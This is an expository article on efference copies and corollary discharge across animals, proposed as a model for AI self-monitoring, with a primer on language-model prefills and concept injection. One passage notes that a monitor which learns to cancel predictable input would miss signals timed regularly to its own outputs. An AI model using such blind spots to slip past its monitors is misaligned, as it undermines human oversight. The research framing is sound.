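# Efference copies and corollary discharge as templates for AI self-monitoring

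## How animals tell their own signals from outside ones

Efference copies and corollary discharges are signals that start from a motor command and go to the parts of the nervous system that process the senses. They let an animal treat sensations caused by its own movement differently from those caused by the outside world. Physiologists have found such signals in worms, crickets, fish, bats, monkeys and people. Engineers have built similar mechanisms into some robots, and researchers are testing whether language models can notice words or internal states that someone else has inserted. For AI, these signals are mainly of interest as a model for monitoring, because a system that predicted the results of its own operations could pick out what it had not predicted. Whether the biology supports that idea depends on the mechanisms, which differ considerably between animals.

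An image slides to the right across the retina both when the scene moves right and when the eye turns left. The cells of the retina respond identically in both cases, so the animal needs other information to tell them apart. *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle"; von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) named the two kinds of input. Reafference is sensory input caused by the animal's own action, while exafference is caused by something outside the animal.

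Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, distinguish corollary discharge from efference copy, two terms that many authors use interchangeably. A corollary discharge is any internal signal that comes from a motor command and changes how the nervous system processes sensory input, whether by weakening or strengthening it. An efference copy is a type of corollary discharge that copies the command and serves to subtract the expected input. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, explain that the broader term is often safer because these signals can branch off at many levels of the motor system and arrive at many levels of sensory processing, so they need not be literal copies of the commands sent to the muscles.

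Some corollary discharges involve no prediction. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* withdraws from a vigorous touch to the veil around its mouth, except while it is feeding. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, a neuron driven by the feeding circuit directly inhibits the neuron that commands withdrawal. This is gating, the blocking of a channel for the duration of an action. The slug doesn't need to estimate what the food will feel like, but while feeding it also fails to withdraw from vigorous touches unrelated to its meal.

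To subtract the expected input, a nervous system also needs a forward model and a comparator. A forward model is a learned predictor that uses a command and the current state of the body to predict the sensory result. The state matters because the same command moves a tired limb less than a fresh one. The comparator subtracts the expected input from the actual input, which leaves the prediction error, called the residual in engineering.

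### Input, prediction and residual

Write *s* for the total input, *r* for the reafference and *e* for the exafference. Then

*s* = *r* + *e*

The forward model *F* takes the command *c* and the current state *x* and returns a prediction, *p* = *F*(*c*, *x*). The comparator computes

residual = *s* − *p* = (*r* − *p*) + *e*

If the prediction *p* exactly matches the reafference *r*, then *r* − *p* is zero and the residual equals the exafference. Suppose a fly turns left at 100 degrees per second in stationary surroundings. The image of the surroundings moves right across its eyes at 100 degrees per second, the forward model predicts 100, and the residual is zero. If the surroundings also rotate to the right at 20 degrees per second, the input is 120 and the residual is 20, which is the exafference.

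The scheme's main weakness follows from the same equation. A residual of 20 can come from movement in the outside world or from a forward model that was wrong by 20, and the animal cannot tell which from the residual alone. The plain sum is also an idealization, because a receptor near the top of its range cannot transmit all of *r* + *e*, and later subtraction cannot recover the missing part.

### The two experiments of 1950

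Both founding experiments used the optokinetic or optomotor response, a reflex in which an animal turns its eyes or body along with rotating surroundings, which keeps the image steady. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, describe the setting that von Holst and Mittelstaedt used. A drone fly of the genus *Eristalis* (a blowfly, according to Fukutomi and Carlson) walked inside a cylinder of vertical black and white stripes. The fly closely followed the cylinder's rotation, yet turned left or right without difficulty when the cylinder stood still.

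A fly that turns left sees the stripes move right, just as it would if the cylinder had rotated to the right. The reflex should then turn the fly back and keep it from turning at all, yet flies turn freely. One possible explanation is gating, in which the nervous system switches the reflex off whenever the fly turns voluntarily. The other is prediction, in which the reflex stays on but a copy of the command cancels the visual motion that the turn produces.

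To decide between them, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that it sat upside down on the body. This reversed the horizontal direction of visual motion. Once the fly had begun to move in either direction, it circled continuously. If the reflex were simply off during voluntary turns, the reversal should have made no difference to them. In the numbers used above, the leftward turn now produces an input of −100 (motion to the left) while the prediction is still +100, so the residual is −200, twice what it would be without the copy. The reflex turns the fly leftward to follow this apparent motion, which produces more of it, so the fly keeps turning. For this explanation to work, the prediction has to specify which way the image will move, not just that a movement is under way.

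Roger Sperry, a neuropsychologist in the United States, independently reached a similar view in the same year and introduced the term corollary discharge. In Fukutomi and Carlson's account, Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish, *Sphaeroides spengleri*, by 180 degrees and covered the other with a foil blinder, and the fish circled much as the fly had. He then removed parts of the nervous system to find out which ones the circling needed. Removing the balance organs, the forebrain, the cerebellum or the inferior lobes had no effect, but the circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (the main visual area of a fish's brain) that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that signals from the eye and the motor system come together in the tectum. The removals are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because removing the tectal region that serves the only uncovered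 eye also removes the visual input that any explanation of the circling requires.

### What the circling leaves open

The fly's circling rules out a reflex that is simply off during voluntary turns, but it does not prove that the fly uses a prediction. According to Heisenberg and Wolf, Mittelstaedt pointed out in 1951 that the behaviour required no copy of the command. It could be the sum of a spontaneous urge to turn and an ordinary reflex that never stops working.

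A simple calculation shows why. Let *u* be the turning speed that the command alone would produce, and let *g* be the strength of the reflex, meaning the turning speed it adds for each degree per second of image motion. In still surroundings the image moves as fast as the fly turns, in the opposite direction if the head is normal and in the same direction if it is upside down. Solving for the steady turning speed gives:

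| Arrangement | Normal head | Head turned 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex off during voluntary turns | *u* | *u* |
| Reflex always on, no copy | *u* / (1 + *g*) | *u* / (1 − *g*) |
| Reflex on, expected motion subtracted | *u* | *u*(1 + *g*) / (1 − *g*) |

When *g* is one half, the reversed fly turns at twice the commanded speed without an efference copy and at three times that speed with one. Once *g* reaches 1, neither arrangement has a steady speed, and the fly turns faster until it reaches the limit of its muscles. The reversed fly would therefore circle continuously with or without a copy. The two arrangements do differ in the normal fly, because the reflex slows its turns unless something cancels the expected motion. But a fly could compensate by issuing a larger command.

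Better evidence came from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Heisenberg and Wolf glued flies to a torque meter, which holds a fly still and measures how hard it tries to turn, and used the measurement to rotate the scene around the fly. The flies produced bursts of torque about half a second long, each moving the scene roughly 30 degrees. During a burst, the flies did not respond when the scene moved in the direction their own turn would cause. When the experimenters moved the scene the opposite way, the flies responded with a fast, vigorous turn. A reflex with no access to the command should respond to both directions, and a closed gate should block both.

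Heisenberg and Wolf later added a replay test in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster* (1988). They let flies steer a scene against a slow imposed drift, recorded how the scene moved, and then showed the same flies exactly the same motion with the steering disconnected. The flies' responses to the replay were 50 and 65 percent smaller for the two patterns used. The flies responded quickly to displacements as small as 0.1 degrees against the expected direction, and they needed less than 100 milliseconds to tell their own motion from outside motion. Heisenberg and Wolf note that there was no sign of such a distinction in earlier housefly experiments, so the result does not hold for flies in general, and it does not establish what the drone fly of 1950 was doing.

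Researchers still dispute how precisely the fruit fly's signal matches the expected input. *A visual efference copy-based navigation algorithm in Drosophila for complex visual environments* (Canelo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the behaviour of flies that were free to rotate with three models: one with no efference copy, one with a graded copy and one with an all-or-none copy. The all-or-none model fitted best because the background scene did not reduce the size of the flies' turns, which suggests that the signal works more like a switch than a subtraction. The journal's assessment called the support incomplete, since the study included no recordings from neurons and the model left out the rapid turns flies make in flight. Other groups' recordings suggest a more graded signal. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025) summarises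 them as showing that the cancelling signal during a spontaneous turn varies from cell to cell with the visual motion expected at each cell, and that it is absent when the fly is correcting for an outside disturbance.

### Where the residual goes

In von Holst's diagram, one branch of the motor command goes to the muscle and another, the efference copy, meets the returning reafference (sensory feedback caused by the movement). Any difference between the two goes on to higher centres. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, Powers (2010) argues that this last step is a mistake. Powers starts from von Holst's observation that a fish can hold itself vertically or on its side, and that its muscles restore this unusual posture, not the normal one, after a disturbance. Powers takes this to mean that the command sets a target for the senses, and that the difference signal measures the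 distance from that target and should go to the muscles to correct the posture. This account needs neither an efference copy nor a forward model.

Campbell and colleagues keep the forward model and still send the residual to the muscles. In their scheme, an intended change goes both to a controller, which issues all the motor commands needed to carry it out, and to a forward model, which predicts the resulting sensor signal and cancels it before it reaches the stabilizing reflex. For the cancellation to be exact, the forward model has to reproduce the whole chain from controller through body to sensor, including delays. The reflex then adds nothing to an intended turn but still responds at full strength to a gust of wind.

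Campbell and colleagues simulated this arrangement on 36 combinations of body and sensor dynamics and measured how long each took to settle within 2 percent of a new target. The mean was 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.79 seconds for ordinary feedback with no sensor delay and 1.18 seconds with a delay of 100 milliseconds. A Smith predictor, an engineering design for delayed systems, took 0.84 seconds. These figures are for forward models that match the system they predict. Campbell and colleagues also use "efference copy" for any signal that does the cancelling, whatever its source, because nobody yet knows how the insect brain generates it.

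### Moving the organ, then blocking the movement

A weaker sensory response during movement is not by itself good evidence of a corollary discharge, because movement also produces sensations. Receptors in muscles and joints respond when an eye or limb moves, and their signals could damp vision or hearing without any signal from the motor command. Fukutomi and Carlson give the gray bat as an unresolved case. Its auditory pathway responds less to the bat's own call than to a playback at the same intensity, although the auditory nerve responds equally to both, so the damping must happen inside the brain. But calling also produces sensations in the throat and mouth, and the experiments could not show whether these or the motor command caused the damping.

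Two manipulations pull the explanations apart. The experimenter can move the sense organ passively, so that there is movement and sensory feedback but no command. In crayfish, some neurons in the optic nerve that respond to moving objects fell silent when the animal moved its eyes, and they also fell silent when the experimenter moved them. Feedback must have done the silencing in the passive case, and it may well have done it in the active case too. The dogfish gave the opposite result. Nerve fibres that inhibit the flow-sensing hair cells along its body fired when the fish swam and stayed quiet when an observer moved it. (This is a corollary discharge that acts on the receptor itself, an exception to the rule that receptors respond alike to either cause.)

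Passive movement never quite reproduces the sensations of active movement, because the muscles are not contracting under load. A stronger test is to block the movement but let the motor command go out. The experimenter paralyses the muscles, often with curare, and records the command from the motor nerves as a "fictive" movement. Without movement there is no reafference, so any change in sensory processing that follows the command must come from a corollary discharge. In goldfish, some neurons in the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the tectum fire in time with flicks of the eyes, and they continued to do so when the eye muscles were paralysed. Cutting the bundle left the eye movements intact, so the neurons were probably not just part of the motor pathway.

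The fruit flies on the torque meter only come close to this test. They could not turn, so no sensation of turning could explain their one-sided response, but they still swung their abdomens and hind legs as if to steer.

If a signal persists when the movement is blocked, it comes from the motor command. This reveals little about what the signal contains, because a signal that only gates sensory input and one that predicts it in detail would both persist during paralysis. Experimenters can test for prediction by changing the sensory result of an action, as experiments in 1950 did by rotating the head or eye, and checking whether the response depends on the mismatch. Later experiments on electric fish studied this in much more detail, including the learned "negative image" that cancels the fish's own pulse. A leading explanation for why some people with schizophrenia hear voices is that similar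 signals fail.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate step called sampling draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, so all of its output becomes part of its input.

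The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position in the text, it starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there, and each layer adds its own result to that vector. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. (Specialists call the running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual of a comparator.) Layers also use activations from earlier positions through an operation called attention, with weights computed afresh for each position. What the model computes at one position can therefore depend on its own earlier computations as well as on the text.

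Chat systems put markers in the sequence to show whose turn is whose, but a developer can still write part of the model's turn. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. Sampling could have produced the same tokens. Prefilled tokens differ from sampled ones in how they entered the sequence, and sometimes in probability, since the model may have given the inserted words almost no chance of coming next.

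Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing its input text. A researcher first finds a vector *v* that stands for a concept, for example by taking the model's average activations on texts about the sea and subtracting its average activations on unrelated texts. While the model processes some other text, the researcher changes the activation *h* at a chosen layer to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The input tokens are the same with and without the injection, so if the model reports something unusual only when the vector is present, that report cannot come from reading the input.

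## Crickets and electric fish: blocking and predicting a self-made signal

A male field cricket, *Gryllus bimaculatus*, sings by rubbing its raised forewings together. The song is about 100 decibels, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Each time the wings close, they make a short pulse of sound called a syllable. Three to five syllables make a chirp, and the cricket chirps two or three times a second, often for hours. Sound this loud makes some hearing neurons less responsive for a while, so a singing cricket could become unable to hear quieter sounds from outside. Its nervous system prevents much of this by damping the hearing pathway when the wings make sound, a process called gating.

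### Songs without sound

In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket* (2003), James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from inside single hearing neurons while crickets sang. They started the song by injecting a drug into the brain, and they compared three groups. Some crickets sang normally. Others had only one forewing left and moved it silently. In the third group, Poulet and Hedwig isolated the nervous system by cutting its connections to the wings, and they tracked the rhythm of the song from a nerve that normally drives the wing muscles.

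One of the neurons, AN1, carries sounds at the pitch of cricket song (4.5 kilohertz) to the brain. During normal song it fired in bursts that reached 183 spikes a second on average. The bursts disappeared during silent song, so they must have been responses to the cricket's own sound. A dip of about 1.6 millivolts in the neuron's voltage usually remained during each chirp, making the neuron less likely to fire. The dip also appeared in four of five recordings from the isolated nervous system, at about 2.2 millivolts, so it came from the song command and not from sensory feedback from the moving wing.

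The isolated preparation was necessary because wing movement affects these neurons. In about 30 percent of the silent-song experiments, the neurons showed excitation during the chirps. Poulet and Hedwig produced the same excitation by moving a wing by hand, even in deafened crickets, but never saw it in the isolated nervous system. Sensory feedback from the wings excited the same cells that the command inhibited.

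The command also acts one step earlier, on the endings of the nerve fibres from the ear, where it reduces the signal they pass to the next neuron. The eardrum and the fibres themselves still respond to the song at full strength. In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge* (2006), Poulet and Hedwig traced both effects to a single type of neuron, which they named the corollary discharge interneuron. A cricket has one pair of them. Few corollary discharges in any animal have been identified this precisely. Fukutomi and Carlson report that when Poulet and Hedwig made this neuron fire, the hearing neurons responded less, and when they silenced it during song, the inhibition disappeared. The neuron plays no part in generating the song, so silencing it alters the cricket's hearing without affecting the song.

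### What the cricket misses while it sings

To measure how much outside sound gets through, Poulet and Hedwig played imitation cricket song to silently singing crickets. AN1 fired bursts of 337 spikes a second between the cricket's own chirps and 97 during them, a reduction of 71 percent. AN2, a neuron tuned to higher pitches that probably detects bats while the cricket is flying, showed a similar drop in its response to high-pitched sounds, from 353 to 108. In their earlier experiments, the response of ON1, a local hearing neuron, had fallen by 67 percent.

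These crickets were making no sound, so everything the gate removed was sound from outside. In the earlier notation, where the input *s* is the sum of the reafference *r* and the exafference *e*, a gate passes on something like *k*(*r* + *e*), reducing both parts by the same proportion. Here *k* is around 0.3. A singing cricket can therefore still hear outside sounds during its chirps, but less well.

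The timing of the inhibition limits how much hearing the cricket loses. Inhibition of AN1 was strongest at the phase of the wingbeat when the neuron would otherwise respond to the cricket's own syllable. In one recording, its firing fell from about 260 spikes a second to about 10 at that phase, then partly recovered before the next syllable. Between chirps the cricket hears normally. A four-syllable chirp at the usual 25 to 30 syllables a second lasts about 150 milliseconds, so the inhibition operates for between a quarter and a half of the time a cricket spends singing.

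Blocking the response to its own chirps keeps the cricket sensitive to sounds in the gaps between them. When Poulet and Hedwig played loud chirps to resting crickets, whose gate was open, AN1 fired 21 percent fewer spikes in response to the quieter pulses that followed, and it took 100 to 200 milliseconds to recover. Loud sound desensitizes ON1 more. In *A corollary discharge maintains auditory sensitivity during sound production* (2002), Poulet and Hedwig imitated the gate by injecting an inhibiting current into a hearing neuron while they played a 100-decibel sound. The neuron stopped responding to the loud sound but kept its response to the quieter sounds that followed.

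Singing also stirs the air, which could disturb a cricket's wind sense. Fine hairs on the cerci, two appendages at the rear of the body, respond to the air currents of an approaching predator, and large neurons called giant interneurons relay the signal and trigger an escape. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that the song command also inhibits these neurons, cutting their response to a puff of air by 40 to 95 percent. This fits earlier behavioural work showing that a singing cricket ignores a gentle puff during a chirp but may fall silent or flee if the puff comes between chirps.

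The corollary discharge interneuron of the hearing system does not inhibit the wind-sensitive neurons, even though its branches reach the ganglion where those neurons receive their input. Schöneich and Hedwig recorded from the interneuron and a wind-sensitive neuron at once, and found that neither driving the interneuron nor silencing it changed the inhibition. The interneuron's spikes also come too late. The wind-sensitive neurons are inhibited as the wings open, but the interneuron fires as the wings close, and its spikes take another 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel down the body. Some other cell, still unidentified, must inhibit the wind-sensitive neurons as the wings open.

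The gate in the wind system acts on particular neurons further in, not on the incoming nerve fibres, so other neurons in the same ganglion can still receive the uncancelled signal. The song doesn't entirely control the hearing gate. In one cricket, a fluctuating air current reduced the interneuron's firing from 4.7 to 2.1 spikes per syllable, which should let more sound through. Schöneich and Hedwig suggest that this restores some hearing when a predator may be close, but they had no behavioural evidence for it.

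### One command, three uses

Mormyrids are African freshwater fish that produce brief electric pulses with an organ in the tail. Most physiological research on them has been on one species, the elephant-nose fish *Gnathonemus petersii*. The fish uses its pulses to signal to other mormyrids and to sense nearby objects, which distort the electric field of each pulse. It also detects the weak, slow electric fields that all animals in water give off, including the worms and insects it eats. Detecting other mormyrids' pulses, sensing objects and sensing prey each use separate receptors and a separate route into the brain. The fish needs to sense its own pulse to detect objects, but that pulse interferes when it listens to neighbours or searches for prey.

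A small group of neurons in the hindbrain commands every pulse, and its corollary discharge has a different effect in each pathway. In the communication pathway, it blocks the signal caused by the fish's own pulse. The receptors there are the most sensitive of the three kinds, and they respond to any pulse, the fish's own or a neighbour's, with one spike at a fixed delay. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, an inhibitory signal from the command reaches the first relay in the brain slightly before the spike from the fish's own pulse and stops the relay neuron from firing. Because the block is brief, a neighbour's pulse at almost any other moment gets through with its timing intact. Mormyrids need that timing to recognise one another by the fine time structure of their pulses.

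A block this brief has to come at the right moment. Pulses last from 0.1 to more than 10 milliseconds depending on the species, and Fukutomi and Carlson's group found that the inhibition comes later in species with longer pulses. The timing can also change within one fish. *Hormonal coordination of motor output and internal prediction* (2023) reports that testosterone altered the fish's pulse and shifted the timing of the inhibition to match. The shift was similar in fish with surgically silenced electric organs, so the fish did not have to sense its new pulse to learn the new timing. WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* locates such changes in a single relay that supplies the communication pathway, the object-sensing pathway and the circuit that paces the pulses, so one adjustment there can retime all three.

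In the object-sensing pathway, the corollary discharge strengthens the response. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the part of the hindbrain where the receptor fibres end, respond more strongly to input that arrives 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command starts, when the fish's own pulse takes effect, than to input at other times. Like the block, this requires information about when the pulse happens but not about what it will feel like.

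### Why blocking fails for the prey sense

The receptors that detect prey respond to the fish's own pulse with a long train of activity that rises above their resting rate and then falls below it. Fukutomi and Carlson report that this response lasts about 100 milliseconds, while Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, report about 200. A resting fish emits one to five pulses a second. At five a second, a 200-millisecond block would last until the next pulse. A fish that is foraging or exploring can reach 60 pulses a second, or one every 17 milliseconds, so the responses to about a dozen successive pulses overlap. Blocking them for their full duration would shut off the prey sense for the whole hunt.

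Subtraction avoids this because it removes the expected response and leaves whatever the prey adds. But while a gate requires only the time of the pulse, subtraction requires the whole time course of the response, including periods when the receptors fire below their resting rate and the correction has to be positive. This time course can change with the fish's surroundings, so a fixed template would soon be wrong.

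### Bell's experiment

Curtis Bell showed in 1981 that the fish learns the template. He paralysed a fish with curare, which silenced its electric organ but left its brain issuing pulse commands, and recorded from neurons in the part of the electrosensory lobe that serves the prey sense. At first, the command alone had no effect on a neuron's firing. Bell then used each command to trigger an electric pulse in the water, replacing the one the fish could no longer make. In the recording that Fukutomi and Carlson reproduce, the neuron at first responded to this pulse by pausing and then firing a burst of spikes. Over several minutes of pairing, this response mostly disappeared.

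Receptor fatigue would have produced the same decline, but it would not explain what happened when Bell switched off the artificial pulse and let the commands continue. The neuron responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of its original response, firing more spikes where there had been a pause and fewer where there had been a burst. This is the negative image, a learned signal equal and opposite to the expected input. It had built up during the pairing and cancelled the pulse, and it became visible once the pulse was removed. It faded over the following minutes.

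In later experiments, Dempsey and colleagues also checked for fatigue by delivering some artificial pulses at times unrelated to any command, before and after the pairing. The neurons' response to these pulses did not shrink.

### The learning rule

The command signal that reaches the electrosensory lobe is brief, so the circuit has to spread it out in time to cancel a response that lasts 100 milliseconds or more. Very many small neurons called granule cells do this by firing at different delays after the command, helped by relay cells that prolong some of their inputs. The granule cells' output fibres all run past the neurons that receive the receptor signal, and form synapses (adjustable connections) on them. Each of these neurons therefore receives signals that together mark every moment after a pulse command.

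These synapses follow an anti-Hebbian rule: they weaken when their input is followed by firing in the receiving cell, whereas a Hebbian synapse would strengthen. In slices of brain tissue, Bell and colleagues found that a synapse weakened if its input came shortly before a broad spike, a type that arises in the cell's dendrites, and strengthened if its input came after one. Suppose the fish's pulse makes the cell fire 30 milliseconds after each command. The granule cell inputs active just before that moment weaken, so the cell gets less excitation at that delay after the next command. At delays where the pulse silences the cell, few broad spikes follow the inputs, so the synapses strengthen and excitation builds up.

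A simplified version fits in two lines. Divide the time after a command into bins. In bin *i*, let *sᵢ* be the response that the stimulus causes and *nᵢ* the contribution of the command through the granule cells. The neuron's output is

*yᵢ* = *sᵢ* + *nᵢ*

and after each pairing the contribution changes by

*nᵢ* → *nᵢ* − *η yᵢ*

where *η* is the learning rate. The negative image *n* is just the prediction *p* with its sign reversed, so *y* is the same residual as before. Take a stimulus that causes responses of 4, 2 and 1 in three successive bins, start with *n* at zero and set *η* to one half:

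| Output of the neuron | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After one pairing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After two pairings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After three pairings | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| After four pairings | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Then command alone, no stimulus | −3.75 | −1.875 | −0.9375 |

The last row shows the mirror image that Bell saw. Negative numbers mean firing below the resting rate. If the commands continue without the stimulus, the same rule halves these values each time, which corresponds to the fading that Bell saw.

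If a prey animal adds 1 to the second bin once, after the four pairings, the output there is 1.125, nearly all of it due to the prey. But the rule also adjusts to this event, changing *n* in that bin from −1.875 to −2.4375. At the next command, with the prey gone, this leaves a trace in the output, which is −0.4375. A high learning rate makes such traces large. The fish learns far more slowly. Cancellation in these experiments takes around 15 minutes, or 4,500 pairings at five commands a second. A single prey animal has little effect on an average over that many pairings, but the slow learning also means that the fish needs minutes to adjust when its own pulse starts to feel different.

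### Cancelling whatever follows the command

The rule works regardless of what caused the input. In all of these experiments the fish's own electric organ was silent, and the neurons learned to cancel a pulse from the experimenters' equipment. The pulse only had to arrive at a consistent delay after the command. Dempsey and colleagues even chose the polarity of their artificial pulse for each neuron so that it always excited the cell, and the neurons still cancelled it.

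Mice give a similar result. The first hearing centre in a mouse's brain, the dorsal cochlear nucleus, has a circuit much like the one in the fish. In an experiment that Fukutomi and Carlson review, researchers played sounds to mice in time with their licking. Neurons in this nucleus gradually responded less to the sounds that went with licking, while they continued to respond reliably to other outside sounds, even during licks. The experimenters chose those sounds, and the mouse's tongue did not make them. (It is less certain in the mouse that the prediction starts from the motor command, since sensations from the tongue could provide the same timing.)

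The circuit therefore separates predictable input from unpredictable input. This usually separates self-made signals from external ones, because in nature few things outside a fish happen at a fixed delay after its pulses. But by this rule, the signal from a neighbour that always fired 20 milliseconds after the fish's own pulse would fade from the prey sense within minutes, and an AI monitor that learned in the same way would have the same blind spot. Conversely, a disturbance that the fish causes at irregular delays stays in the output as though it came from outside.

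### From ten pulses a second to sixty

Until 2019, researchers had tested the negative image only at about five commands a second, the usual rate in paralysed fish. A wild fish can issue commands slowly for a long time while resting, then abruptly speed up when it begins to hunt. If the negative image worked only at the rate where the fish had learned it, it would fail at the start of every hunt.

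Dempsey and colleagues controlled the command rate by electrically stimulating the pathway that triggers the commands. They paired commands with artificial pulses at 10 per second for 10 to 20 minutes, then tested the neurons at several rates. They measured residual power, which is the power of the response after learning divided by its power before learning. For comparison, they trained other neurons at every rate they later tested.

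| Rate tested (per second) | Residual power, trained at 10 only | Residual power, trained at all rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The columns hardly differ, so what the neurons learned at the low rate carried over almost completely. The cancellation was modest, though. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a residual power of 0.63 means that the response at 60 pulses a second still had about 80 percent of its original amplitude when the experiments ended. Longer training might reduce it further.

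The carry-over was unexpected given existing accounts of the circuit. Dempsey and colleagues built a computer model with about 20,000 granule cells and trained it at 10 pulses a second. At that rate it cancelled the response better than the real neurons did, but at 60 pulses a second it overshot, producing a large error of the opposite sign. In machine-learning terms, the model had overfitted, meaning that its synaptic strengths suited the training conditions too exactly.

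The model matched the fish only after two changes, neither of which was sufficient alone. The first was strong regularization, a standard remedy for overfitting that keeps a model's adjustable values close to a default. Each synapse drifted back towards a baseline strength with a time constant of 10 seconds, instead of the original 1,000. This improved the match. The second was to make the inputs to the granule cells more realistic, based on recordings of 28 real cells. The model's granule cells had become more and more excited during a rapid series of commands, because each input arrived before the effect of the last had worn off. This did not happen in the real cells, whose inputs deliver a short burst of spikes for each command and fewer spikes per burst at high rates.

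According to Dempsey and colleagues, strong regularization keeps the synapses similar to one another, so the negative image can't depart far from the average activity of all the granule cells. That average falls during a rapid series of pulses, as does the receptors' response. In their account, the average therefore already has roughly the right shape for the prediction at rates the fish has not practised. They had no direct evidence that the fish's synapses are regularized this way, and they tested only one sort of change, an abrupt step from a low rate to higher ones.

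### Whether cancellation helps the fish

A smaller response to its own pulse helps the fish only if it then detects other things better. Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018), in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, tested this with stimuli that resembled prey. Negative images improved both the neurons' encoding of these stimuli and the fish's behavioural detection of them. Both got worse when the experimenters disrupted the synaptic learning. This is stronger evidence that cancellation helps the fish than recordings of cancellation alone, because a circuit could in principle remove the fish's own pulse but also damage the prey signal.

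A fish's own electric signal is harder to predict when the fish is swimming naturally than when it is paralysed. The electric organ is in the tail, so each bend of the tail moves it relative to the receptors on the head and body, and the effect of a given movement depends on what is nearby. The command to fire a pulse contains no information about the tail's movement or the surroundings. In *An Internal Model of Sensorimotor Context in Freely Swimming Electric Fish*, Wallach and Sawtell recorded from swimming fish and found that the object-sensing system, which also forms negative images, cancels movement-related input effectively even though this input depends strongly on the surroundings. To do this, the system must use more information than the command provides.

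The learning rule pushes a neuron's output towards zero, which makes it puzzling how the rest of the brain could use the prediction. Muller, Abbott and Sawtell, in *A Biophysical Basis for Learning and Transmitting Sensory Predictions*, propose a solution based on recordings and modelling. Some cells in the electrosensory lobe produce two kinds of spike, the broad ones in the dendrites and narrow ones that travel down the axon to other cells. Their interaction lets the same cell learn a prediction and send it onwards.

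### Fish that rely on timing

The electric fish of South America, the gymnotiforms, evolved their electric organs independently of the mormyrids. Some emit separate pulses as mormyrids do, but no corollary discharge of the pulse command reaches the early stages of their electric sense. Nogueira and Caputi (2011), in *Timing Actions to Avoid Refractoriness*, studied how one such species, *Gymnotus omarorum*, still favours its own pulses over a neighbour's when it senses objects.

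The first relay neurons in the fish's fast electrosensory pathway fire one spike per pulse and then respond poorly for 10 to 15 milliseconds. The fish briefly speeds up its own rhythm when foreign pulses come close to its own. A neighbour's pulses then tend to arrive during the unresponsive period after the fish's own pulse, and seldom just before its next one, when they would spoil the response to it. The relay neurons therefore don't need a signal identifying which pulses are the fish's own.

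To test this, Nogueira and Caputi recorded the timing of real encounters between a fish's pulses and artificial interfering ones, and replayed it as identical electric currents into single relay neurons in brain slices. Currents timed like the fish's own pulses failed to produce a spike 14 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for those timed like the artificial pulses. When they shuffled the intervals between the fish's own pulses, the failure rates became 28.9 and 28.8 percent, so the advantage had come entirely from when the fish fired.

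The mormyrids' closest relative, *Gymnarchus niloticus*, also seems to lack a corollary discharge of its electric organ, which produces a continuous wave. Fukutomi and Carlson note that mormyrids vary their pulse rate much more than the pulse-emitting gymnotiforms do. They suggest that a corollary discharge may be useful mainly when a fish's pulses are too irregular to predict from their rhythm alone.

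## Monkeys: separating one's own eye and head movements from outside motion

Timing alone helps some electric fish favour their own pulses, but it would be of little use for eye movements. Monkeys and people shift their gaze about twice a second with rapid jumps called saccades. These differ in direction and size, so to keep track of where things are, the brain needs information about where each jump will take the eyes as well as when it will happen. Researchers have traced a pathway that carries this information in rhesus monkeys. They have also studied how the monkeys' brains distinguish voluntary head movements from imposed ones, where cancellation seems to work differently than in the electric fish.

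### A copy of the eye command

The pathway starts in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps trigger saccades. It runs through a relay in the thalamus, the mediodorsal nucleus, to the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex that responds to visual input and helps plan saccades.

A corollary discharge is hard to identify in a brain as complex as a monkey's because a command and its copy look alike in a recording. Sommer and Wurtz (2008), in *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements*, therefore set four criteria. The signal has to start in a region that produces movements but travel away from the muscles. It has to precede the movement and specify its timing and direction. Silencing the signal should leave simple movements intact but disrupt tasks that depend on information about the movement.

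Sommer and Wurtz had checked the route in *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. I* (2004), using electrical stimulation to find thalamic cells that received input from the colliculus and sent output to the frontal eye field. About three quarters of these relay cells fired more just before a saccade. Most were tuned to a limited range of saccade sizes and directions, always towards the opposite side of the visual field. According to *Ascending and descending motor pathways converge in the centrolateral nucleus*, some of the colliculus's output cells have branching axons that reach both the brainstem and the thalamus, which suggests that the same command travels towards both the muscles and the cortex.

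### The double-step task

Sommer and Wurtz tested the last criterion with the double-step task, which a monkey cannot do by sight alone. Two targets flash one after the other and disappear before the monkey's eyes move. The monkey then has to look at the two locations in order, in total darkness.

Suppose the first target is 10 degrees to the right of the starting point and the second is 10 degrees directly above the first. Seen from the starting point, the second target was 10 degrees right and 10 degrees up. To aim the second saccade, the brain has to subtract the first one from this remembered position:

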